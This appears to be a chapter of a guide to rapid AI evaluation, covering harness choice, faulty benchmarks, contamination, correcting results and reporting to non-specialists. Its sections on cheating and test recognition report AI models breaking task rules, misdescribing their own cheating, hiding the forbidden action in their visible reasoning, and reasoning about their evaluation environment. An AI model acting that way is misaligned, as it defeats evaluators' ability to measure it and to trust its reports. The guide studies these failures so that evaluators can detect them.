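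The 99.9% soon appeared in the press, including TNW's launch coverage, next to a score of 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but a legislator who saw only the first comparison would have thought it was much larger.

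OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its products, because those match real use. Epoch warns that tailoring a harness to each model makes direct comparisons difficult and risks tuning the harness to the test. ARC Prize considers the two harnesses useful for different questions and now publishes both scores, clearly labelled. That seems the best solution. Someone worried about what Astra can do should pay more attention to the 99.9% score, because attackers and ordinary users can have the better harness too. Comparing companies requires the same harness for each or, if that isn't possible, the best harness for each.

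The effect extends beyond puzzle games. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Epoch found that switching only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores also rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its setup in February 2026, so Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows only results from the new version by default. Anyone who compared a January score with a March one could have mistaken the upgrade for progress in AI.

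A team can run about 20 of its tasks in a second harness, preferably one the developer recommends. So few tasks will reveal only a large difference in scores between the harnesses, but a difference that large could change the decision. If the team finds such a difference, it should report both scores.

### Broken and impossible tasks

A model can also fail because the question is unanswerable or the marking scheme is wrong. The SWE-bench audits show how common this can be even in tests that experts have checked. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified describes a fault in a real software project. The model changes the code, and automatic tests, which the model can't see, check whether the repair works. Three software developers screened each of the 500 problems before the benchmark came out in 2024.

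*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The automatic tests for 35.5% of the problems were too strict and rejected repairs that worked. In one case, a repair could pass only if it used a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description had left out.

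OpenAI selected these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the rest. Epoch had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found similar problems in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how software flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

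Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests were too strict, but others were so lax that incomplete repairs could pass, so it is hard to say whether the published scores were too low or too high. The best models had scored 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems, had faults too. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). In June, after human checks, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, which left 338 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Every model's score went up, but the rankings stayed similar (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The original benchmark had therefore ranked the models fairly well but understated how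 many such problems they could solve.

Questions written for a rapid evaluation are usually short, but their official answers can still be wrong, for example because the law changed last month. When every system fails the same question, a subject expert should answer it without seeing the official answer. She should also check an equal number of questions that the systems were marked as getting right, because checking only the failures misses mistakes that raised the score. For 20 short questions, this takes a morning.

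Faulty questions must be removed for every system tested, and the team should report how many it removed and how much that could change scores. Epoch does this for the 16 SWE-bench Verified problems that don't run reliably on its computers. It calculates that leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller because at least one model had already solved 11 of them.

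### Contamination

A model that saw the test questions or answers during training may do well on the test without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. Hurried teams risk this whenever they reuse a public benchmark.

OpenAI tested SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get each model to reproduce a problem or its solution. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes, in some cases word for word. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its prompts, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that each model's training data included some of the benchmark, but not how much of its score came from memory.

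Testers can also cause contamination. Gringras cites an audit of 255 studies, which found that within a year researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models they were testing. A team that wants to reuse its questions should find out whether the company trains on users' conversations, and opt out if it can.

Contamination matters less when the claim is only that a chatbot knows a fact. If a charity asks a chatbot for the winter fuel payment deadline, it hopes the chatbot learned the date from an official page. Memorised answers become a problem when the claim covers new cases, such as whether the chatbot can work out if a particular pensioner qualifies.

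If an answer includes details missing from the question, the system may have seen the question in training. To check, the team can take 20 questions and change names, amounts or dates so that the right answers change. If the system gets 18 of the originals right but only 11 of the altered ones, the team shouldn't use the original score as evidence of ability. A small drop might be chance, or the altered questions might be slightly harder.

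### Models that cheat on tasks

Models that can use tools sometimes break a task's rules to get a better result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it examined attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to. There were 475 runs per model, according to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates at 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

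The rates count attempts to cheat, including unsuccessful ones. AISI treats them as minimums because it found the attempts with another language model, which may have missed some. People at AISI also review transcripts for all its published capability results, and as far as AISI knows, no model has cheated successfully in those.

An evaluator can't rely on a model to say whether it cheated. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models' visible reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

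METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that cheating could determine the whole result. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, so it calculated the time horizon in three ways:

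| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule has a weakness. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The test has few long tasks, with only five of the 228 designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

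The interval for METR's usual rule ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates, because it doesn't cover uncertainty about which rule is right. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones. A team whose main measurement fails may be able to say something useful from other evidence, provided it explains why it dropped the number.

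Evaluators should choose a scoring rule in the analysis plan, before they know which rule produces the most striking result. During the test they should read the transcript of every success on a hard task, starting with any that came suspiciously quickly, and then recalculate the result under the other rules. Software can help. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, built a tool that searches the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating.

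Checking takes time, and AISI warns that it may be difficult when outside evaluators are under pressure to work quickly. This is much less of a concern for a charity that asks a chatbot short questions about housing law, because the chatbot has few rules to break.

### Models that recognise a test

A companion chatbot that recognises a test might answer a numbered list of questions about self-harm carefully but handle a teenager's rambling message much less well. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment to a substantial degree, although that alone doesn't prove that the reasoning changed the model's behaviour.

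If a model recognises tests, a reassuring result is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think a traditional pre-release test can settle the matter, since evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

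A rapid team can rewrite 20 of its prompts to look like real messages, with typing errors, irrelevant details and no sign that they came from a list, and then compare the replies to both versions. It can also search transcripts for remarks about tests or evaluators. If the system behaves worse when the messages look real, the team should rewrite the rest of its prompts the same way. If there is no difference, the system may still recognise both versions as tests, so the report should limit its claim to behaviour under test conditions.

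### Questions chosen because they fail

Finally, testers may bias the result by how they choose questions. Suppose someone asks a tax chatbot 200 questions and it gets 20 wrong. She keeps those 20, adds 20 that it got right "for balance" and reports that it got half of the questions wrong. The answers she counted are real, but the chatbot's error rate on the original 200 questions was 10%. A team can inflate the error rate less obviously by replacing questions that seem too easy after a trial run, or by rewording a question until the chatbot gets it wrong.

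Choosing questions this way also makes comparisons unfair. Suppose she gives the 20 failed questions to a second chatbot that is just as good. If the two chatbots' errors are unrelated, the second will get only about two of them wrong. The first will look ten times worse because she chose questions it had got wrong. For a fair comparison, she would need to choose the questions without looking at either chatbot's answers.

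A reader should be suspicious if the team can't say how many questions it tried and rejected. To check its question set, a team can ask someone who hasn't seen the answers to write 20 more questions from the same instructions. If the error rate is 40% on the original questions and 10% on the new ones, the original set probably contains many questions that somebody picked for their difficulty.

### Which shortcuts are acceptable

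Nobody can finish a test in a fortnight without shortcuts. The classification below is a judgement about which shortcuts leave the main claim valid.

| Class | Shortcut | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Reusing a validated test | Other people have already checked the questions and answers, though the team should look for recent audits |
| Acceptable | Narrowing the scope | A test can answer a smaller question well, as long as nobody presents it as the answer to the larger one |
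| Acceptable if disclosed | Testing in one language | The result may be sound for that language, but other speakers may get worse answers |
| Acceptable if disclosed | Using one harness | The score applies to the model and harness together, so readers need to know which harness it was |
| Acceptable if disclosed | Checking only some of an automated grader's marks | A random check gives an estimate of the grader's errors, and readers need to know how large the check was |
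| Not acceptable | Reading no transcripts | The team can't distinguish a real failure from a blank reply, or a real success from cheating |
| Not acceptable | Claiming absence from a quick negative result | A failed attempt may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough |
| Not acceptable | Picking prompts after seeing the answers | The testers' choices determine the rate, and more data won't correct it |

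Reusing a test looks safest when the test is simple and established. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, with scores from its own runs and found that most matched closely. But passing a careful expert review, as SWE-bench Verified did, doesn't validate a test permanently. A team that finds no recent audit of a test can have an expert check 20 of its questions before using the rest.

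OpenAI would probably object to a single generic harness even if the testers disclosed it in a footnote, because many readers will remember only the score. Requiring two harnesses for every test would be too much for a small team, but the objection is a good reason to name the harness in the same sentence as the score. Disclosing a partial check of the graders would not satisfy Arawjo unless the team also used the check to adjust the result.

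How many transcripts to read is also debatable. AISI's manual reviews are the safer standard when a result could affect national security. A small team with 2,000 chatbot answers can't do the same, and software can miss problems it wasn't set up to detect. A reasonable minimum is to read every result that would change the decision, plus a random sample of 30 others.

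## Checking a result before release and correcting it afterwards

Most teams leave their checks until the end, so any earlier delay leaves less time for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an idea of how long checking takes. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, then makes about 1,000 runs on a separate test set. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people review the runs that look like cheating.

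### A ten-day schedule

This suggested schedule is for three or four people testing a chatbot with short questions. Almost half of it is for checking.

| Day | Work | Finished by the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the claim and threshold, choose a method, book two outside reviewers | One-sentence claim |
| 2 | Write the analysis plan and the questions, and have an expert check the answers | Dated one-page plan |
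| 3 | Pilot 15 spare questions from start to finish, including grading | Faults fixed |
| 4 | Freeze the questions and grading instructions, start the main run | Frozen test set |
| 5 | Finish the main run | All raw answers saved, including failures |
| 6 | Grade the answers and read transcripts | First result |
| 7 | A second person reruns a sample and recalculates the result | Draft sent to the reviewers and the developer |
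| 8 | Outside review and developer's comments | Serious objections received |
| 9 | Remaining comments, corrections | Final text and a log of changes |
| 10 | Release | Published report and data |

The analysis plan fits on one page because it records only the choices that someone might later be tempted to change. It states the claim and threshold, the product and account type, the number of questions and repeats, the grading method, and the rules for excluding answers and counting crashes. It also says which results the team would call inconclusive. The team emails the plan to the reviewers and the person who requested the test, so that several people have a dated copy. If the questions must stay secret, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes a word.

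The team keeps the pilot questions out of the test set. After the freeze, it can still remove a broken question if it logs the reason.

On day 7, someone who took no part in the main run repeats a random sample of questions, using her own account and only the written instructions. Suppose the main run found errors in 12% of answers. If she reruns 24 questions, she should find about three errors, and chance alone would produce seven or more only about one time in fifty. If she finds seven, the two runs probably differed, perhaps because one account had web search turned off. A rerun this small will miss subtle faults. She also recalculates the main figure from the raw answers, which takes about an hour and catches mistakes such as a spreadsheet formula that omits the last 40 rows.

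If the team loses a day or two, it should first narrow the scope, for example by dropping a third product or a second language. Next, it can ask fewer questions and report a wider interval, and then cut the outside review from 48 hours to 24. It should keep the plan, at least half a day of piloting, the transcript reading and the recalculation, because without them it may never notice if the result is wrong.

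Missing the deadline is justified if the team finds a fault that could move the result across the threshold and can't fix it in time. Wanting a narrower interval isn't a good enough reason, and neither is a company's request for more time. A team that will miss the deadline can usually still deliver something on time. For example, if it has ten confirmed cases of dangerous advice but no reliable rate, it can report the ten cases and say when the rate will follow.

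### Outside review in 48 hours

Two days is enough for a useful review if the team prepares for it. The reviewers see the analysis plan on day 2, when their objections are still easy to address. On day 7 they get the draft, the questions, the grading instructions, a spreadsheet of every graded answer and 30 randomly chosen transcripts. The team asks them whether the evidence supports the main sentence and what is most likely to be wrong with it. Within 24 hours, the reviewers send any objection that could overturn the result, and within 48 hours they send smaller points.

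One reviewer should know the subject and the other should know how to test AI systems. It helps if one of them is likely to dislike the conclusion. If a reviewer disagrees with the team and there is no time to resolve it, the report should describe the disagreement. It should also list what each reviewer checked, since a name alone looks like an endorsement.

### The developer's comments

The developer may know things that the team doesn't, such as whether its app was switching users between two models that week. The team can use this knowledge without giving the developer a veto if both agree on the rules in writing before the test.

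| The developer may | The developer may not |
|---|---|
| Correct facts, such as the version or settings | Choose which results appear |
| Suggest another explanation for a result | Rewrite the conclusions |
| Ask the team to redact personal data, security weaknesses or genuine trade secrets | Redact a result because it is embarrassing |
| Write a short response for publication with the report | Delay the release by not replying |

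Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did something similar in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They assessed safety reports from three AI companies, sent each company's safety team a summary of their judgements, and considered any objections before finalising the judgements. If an evaluation covers several companies, all of them should get the same 48 hours.

A developer may also argue that the test setup was unfair, as OpenAI did about ARC Prize's score for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that are available to every customer and not developed for the benchmark. He ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's score had put OpenAI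 at a disadvantage. Other evaluators can similarly accept a correction if they would accept the same one from any company. If there's no time to rerun the test, they can publish the original score next to the objection.

Sending the draft early also gives the company time to fix the failures before the report comes out. That is good for users, but the company may then dismiss the result as out of date. The team should save dated recordings before sending the draft, then report both the failures and the fixes.

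Readers need to know about any payment, free credits or early access, because a company can withdraw such support. A few sentences near the main result are enough, for example: "The developer gave us £3,000 of free credits. It read the draft for 48 hours, corrected two dates and asked us to remove one prompt, which we did for safety reasons. It did not choose the questions or approve the conclusions." The team should mark each redaction where it occurs and give the reason. If a redaction removes evidence that the main claim depends on, the team has to weaken the claim or support it in another way.

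### What to publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemicals or biological agents. The standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, is a checklist of 28 questions in six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, a comparison such as human performance, and the interpretation of the results. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can do well if the report describes it fully. Most of the questions would suit a test of a benefits chatbot equally well.

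Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were among the most detailed at the time. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so Reed and colleagues counted 23. At least one report fully satisfied each of eight criteria, and at least one partly satisfied each of another eight. No report met the remaining seven. None included an example question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

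Missing details can mislead readers. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. But a reader who didn't know that the easier, single-answer format might hide a difference could have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

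Three reports are a small sample, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM. They acknowledged that others might reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. Their overall impression was that companies' reports had become more detailed over time.

A checklist is only useful if people fill it in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that collects most of the information automatically from existing databases. For each result, the software shows whether the basic settings needed to rerun the test are recorded, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary. If settings are missing, the technical view lists them, while the summary includes a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

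When Reuel and colleagues applied the software to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting. This may overstate the problem, because a setting that a company published in a PDF might be missing from the databases. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers' contained none. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 52% of these their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. A rerun by a second person is therefore worthwhile even when the first run seemed to go well.

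A small team that kept notes can write up the essentials in about an hour:

| Item | What to publish in the first hour | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name shown and the account type | Confirming it with the developer |
| Dates | First and last day of testing | – |
| Settings | Search, memory, reasoning level, length limits, filters and harness | Results under other settings |
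| Prompts | The full list, or one example if the rest must stay private | Checking every prompt for hazards |
| Sample | Number of questions and repeats, and how the team chose them | Evidence that they resemble real use |
| Grading | The instructions and who or what did the grading | Agreement between graders |
| Exclusions | Each question removed, with the reason | Recalculating the result with it included |
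| Failed runs | How many there were and how the team counted them | Finding out why they failed |

The way a team counts crashed runs can change a score considerably. Suppose a model completes 150 of 200 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on 30. Its score is 75% if crashes count as failures and 88% if the team leaves them out. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, unfinished tasks count as incorrect. That rule is reasonable for comparing products, but a team that publishes the numbers of completed, failed and crashed tasks lets readers apply a different one.

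Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest narrow redactions, such as removing a reference to a specific pathogen but leaving the rest of the question readable. A small charity may not get an institute's attention within two days, but one of the charity's outside reviewers could, for example, check and vouch for the prompts that made a companion chatbot describe methods of self-harm. The team also has to remove personal data. If it wants to reuse its questions, it can keep most of them private and publish one example, which carries little risk of contamination.

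### Version numbers and expiry dates

A released result should have a version number and a date. The first release can be 1.0. A correction that changes the conclusion, the questions or the scoring makes it 2.0, and any other correction makes it 1.1.

The team should also state when the result expires, which is usually when the company changes the product. Because companies don't always announce changes, the team can add a time limit of perhaps three months, or ask the same 20 questions every month and withdraw the result if the answers change noticeably. The team can also state the range in which the result is reliable. In May 2026, for example, METR added a warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

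### METR's corrected time horizons

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t))).

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty for steep curves, so all the curves were slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so the point where they succeed half the time is near the longest tasks in the data. A shallower curve reaches that point at a longer task length, which makes the model look more capable.

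METR (2026) reports that correcting the mistake reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The new figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. The correction was small compared with METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Other reasonable choices mattered more. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

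METR explained the cause and size of the error and which models it affected most, and added a dated entry to its list of updates. But it kept the version label "Time Horizon 1.1", which it had introduced in January when it expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228. Anyone who quotes a 1.1 figure therefore has to give its date too.

### ARC Prize's rescored launch results

ARC Prize changed its scoring rules rather than correcting a calculation. In ARC-AGI-3, a model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person:

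level score = (person's actions / model's actions)², up to a cap.

The baseline was originally the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the median player on each level became the baseline and the cap rose from 100% to 115%. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wanted a baseline that reflected more typical play and didn't depend on one unusually efficient run. It also replaced fifteen games with new versions.

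Because the formula squares the ratio, a modest change in the baseline can have a large effect. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 14 and the model 100, the model's score on that level rises from 1% to about 2%. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave these launch scores in its March and April versions:

| Model | March version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
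| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The best launch score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, and the top model changed. A journalist's claim in March that every leading model scored below 1% would still have been correct in April, but a claim that Google's model was ahead would not. Both scoring changes tend to raise scores, so they don't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell. ARC Prize may have used different games or runs, but its changelog doesn't include the old and new scores or a reason for the difference.

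The April paper also contains traces of the old rules. Its section on scoring uses the median-based baseline, but a later section uses the second-best player. Its formula squares the ratio after applying the cap, which would allow a level score of 132%, although the text gives the maximum as 115%. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that the official scoring software applies the cap after squaring. It also includes its own tables of how the human baselines changed in the fifteen replaced games. ARC Prize could have saved other researchers some of this work by publishing the old and new figures side by side. Before issuing a correction, a team should search all its documents for the old number.

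### When a provisional result outlives its correction

Critics of rapid evaluations worry that people will remember a provisional number and never see the correction. ARC Prize's revision is some evidence for this. In late July, more than three months after the rule changed, The Decoder's article about the launch still described the second-best player as the baseline. Readers can also miss caveats. In January 2026, a researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper said in a note for METR that many people overstate how precise its time horizons are.

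These examples are weaker evidence against working quickly, because neither organisation was rushing to meet a ten-day deadline. Slow studies also need corrections, and people may trust them more before they are corrected. If evaluators hold back a provisional result, policymakers may rely on the company's own figures or a screenshot from social media instead.

The objection is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse, because a correction that arrives after the vote may be useless. The team should then release only claims that would still be true after the corrections it can foresee. For ARC-AGI-3 in March, that meant reporting that every model scored below 1% and leaving out the ranking.

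The team can also make a correction easier to notice. It can put the version and date inside every chart, because people share charts without their captions. It can label early results as provisional, as ARC Prize does with "preview" scores, and keep the old figures on the same web page, clearly marked as out of date. A correction is unlikely to reach people through shared databases. Evaluation Cards has a field for marking a model or benchmark as superseded, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty throughout their collection. The team should keep a list of everyone who received the original result and send them the correction directly. If the correction reverses the finding, someone should phone the person who asked for the test and ask who else has used the figure.

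## Reporting findings to people who are not specialists

Most readers want far less detail about a test than the team that ran it has. Wei warns that a busy policymaker may have about a minute for a one-page summary, and RAND writes its executive summaries so that people can skim them in that time. At an ordinary speed, people read about 240 words in a minute.

Decision makers mostly need the gist, meaning a simple account of the risk or benefit that they can act on. Research cited by Schwartz and Waters on how experts communicate with lay people suggests that more technical detail seldom helps. Technical results without context can even leave decision makers less sure what to do.

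### A one-page summary

The format below puts the most important parts first, so a reader who stops after two rows still knows the answer and why it matters. The word counts are rough targets and add up to 240.

| Part | What to write | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The finding, its range and its main limit | 40 |
| Decision | What the reader has to decide, and which side of the threshold the result is on | 30 |
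| How sure the team is | How confident the team is in each claim, and why | 45 |
| What the team tested | The product, the questions, the number of answers and who graded them | 55 |
| What it did not test | Anything nearby that a reader might assume it tested | 30 |
| What would change the answer | Product updates or new evidence | 40 |

Settings and other technical details belong in the full report, which the summary should link to. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) recommends a similar link for its proposed AI "nutrition label", a short, standard summary of a product's effects on people. A sceptical reader could follow the link to the measurements and transcripts behind each statement.

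The row on what the team did not test is probably the hardest to write. The team can't list everything, so it should list only what readers might wrongly assume it tested. If a team has counted an AI tutor's marking errors in algebra, it should say that it didn't test geometry or measure how much pupils learn, but it doesn't need to say that it didn't test the tutor's Portuguese.

The team can check what readers assume by showing an outsider the page for one minute, taking it away, and asking her what the team found and what she would do about it. If she says the tutor teaches badly, the first row needs rewriting. Testing the page on two or three people this way will usually reveal the worst misunderstandings.

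There is little evidence about how officials read AI test results. The closest is a set of interviews that Reuel and colleagues conducted in early 2026 while developing Evaluation Cards. (Their paper gives the number of interviews as 12 in some places and 10 in others.) Everyone they interviewed about policy wanted to know who had reported a result, and said policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time. The plain-language view in Evaluation Cards therefore states what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

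The participants generally liked the tool, and one described the time it saved as "huge". But Reuel and colleagues recruited them through their own networks, mostly in North America. They also asked for opinions without checking whether participants understood the results, so the positive feedback doesn't show that they did.

### Connecting a score to a decision

Suppose a team copies 100 volunteers' voices with a cheap cloning tool, and a bank's telephone security system accepts 12 of the copies. (The bank and all the figures are invented.) A minister can't do much with "12%" alone. Wei advises adding the risk, the threshold and the policy measure. Here, the risk is that someone with a short recording of a customer could get into the account about 12 times in 100, or plausibly 7 to 20. The threshold might be the 1 in 100 that the banking regulator allows. The policy measure might be a requirement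 that banks ask for a second form of identification, if the regulator has the power to impose one. With this information, the minister would know to contact the regulator.

A threshold also helps when a risk grows slowly. Wei mentions the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last but the increases add up. If five successive models score 40, 46, 52, 58 and 64 on a test of dangerous knowledge, each of the last four reports can truthfully describe a small increase. A reader who knows that experts set the danger level at 60 will notice that the last model has passed it.

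Reuel and colleagues are more cautious. Their software gives no grades or pass marks, because whether a score is good enough depends on the country and the use. That makes sense for a database with thousands of different users, but a rapid evaluation usually has one decision maker, who can set the threshold before the test. The team can then report which side of the threshold the result falls on without deciding for itself what is good enough.

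### Where evidence ends and advocacy begins

A team can point out a policy measure without recommending it, though some people would call even that lobbying. In the bank example, the regulator can require a second form of identification. The team hasn't tested whether this would have stopped the 12 copies. Whether the regulator should require it depends on things the test didn't measure, such as the cost to banks and the inconvenience to customers who forget their passwords.

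A team can influence a decision without recommending anything. For example, if its report mentions only one option, readers may assume there are no others. Listing the options the decision maker is already considering, including doing nothing, is fairer. A team that prefers one of them can say so on a separate page under its own name.

Wording and examples can also slant a report. If the estimate ranges from 9 to 29 in 100, a team that reports only "as many as 29 in 100" or only "as few as 9 in 100" is arguing for one side. So is a team that illustrates an error rate with the most shocking answer it collected. It could instead pick an error at random, or label the shocking one as the worst it found. To check for bias, the team can ask someone who opposes the proposed rule to mark every sentence they consider unfair.

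Campaign groups have good reason to publish a recommendation, since their job is to persuade and a company's lobbyists will interpret the result if nobody else does. But it is better to keep the recommendation separate from the findings, because a legislator who disagrees with the group's demands may still trust its figures if she can read them on their own.

### Experiments on communicating uncertainty

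Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, four online with 4,249 participants in total and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. That vague statement reduced trust in the number by three quarters of a standard deviation, while the range had no significant effect.

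Van der Bles and colleagues combined the four online experiments and found that a range reduced trust slightly, but much less than a vague statement did. The table gives the changes in trust, measured in standard deviations, compared with showing no uncertainty.

| What readers rated | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
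| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

One of these experiments was about migration, a more contested subject. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but uncertainty affected them much as it affected everyone else. This is mildly encouraging for anyone reporting on AI during a political dispute.

On the BBC website, readers of a real news article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they didn't trust it or the statisticians significantly less. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't significantly change how certain the figure seemed. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that vague statements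 of uncertainty reduced trust in the information more than ranges did, and advises against phrases such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

These studies concern the public's trust in statistics, so they can't establish how a legislator would react to a chatbot's error rate. Trusting a number is also different from understanding it. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed to people. Without context, people may not be able to tell whether a range is wide. A summary should therefore explain what the width means for the decision, for example that the range is too wide to show which of two products is better.

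### How people read words such as "likely"

Many reports describe uncertainty in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives these words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%.

Readers often understand words for probability differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered. The volunteers estimated the probability the writers meant each word to convey. Some saw only the words, others could also open the IPCC's table of meanings, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each word.

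A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%. Suppose evaluators report that a symptom checker is very unlikely to miss a heart attack. If doctors read the phrase as these volunteers did, half of them would think the checker misses a third of heart attacks or more.

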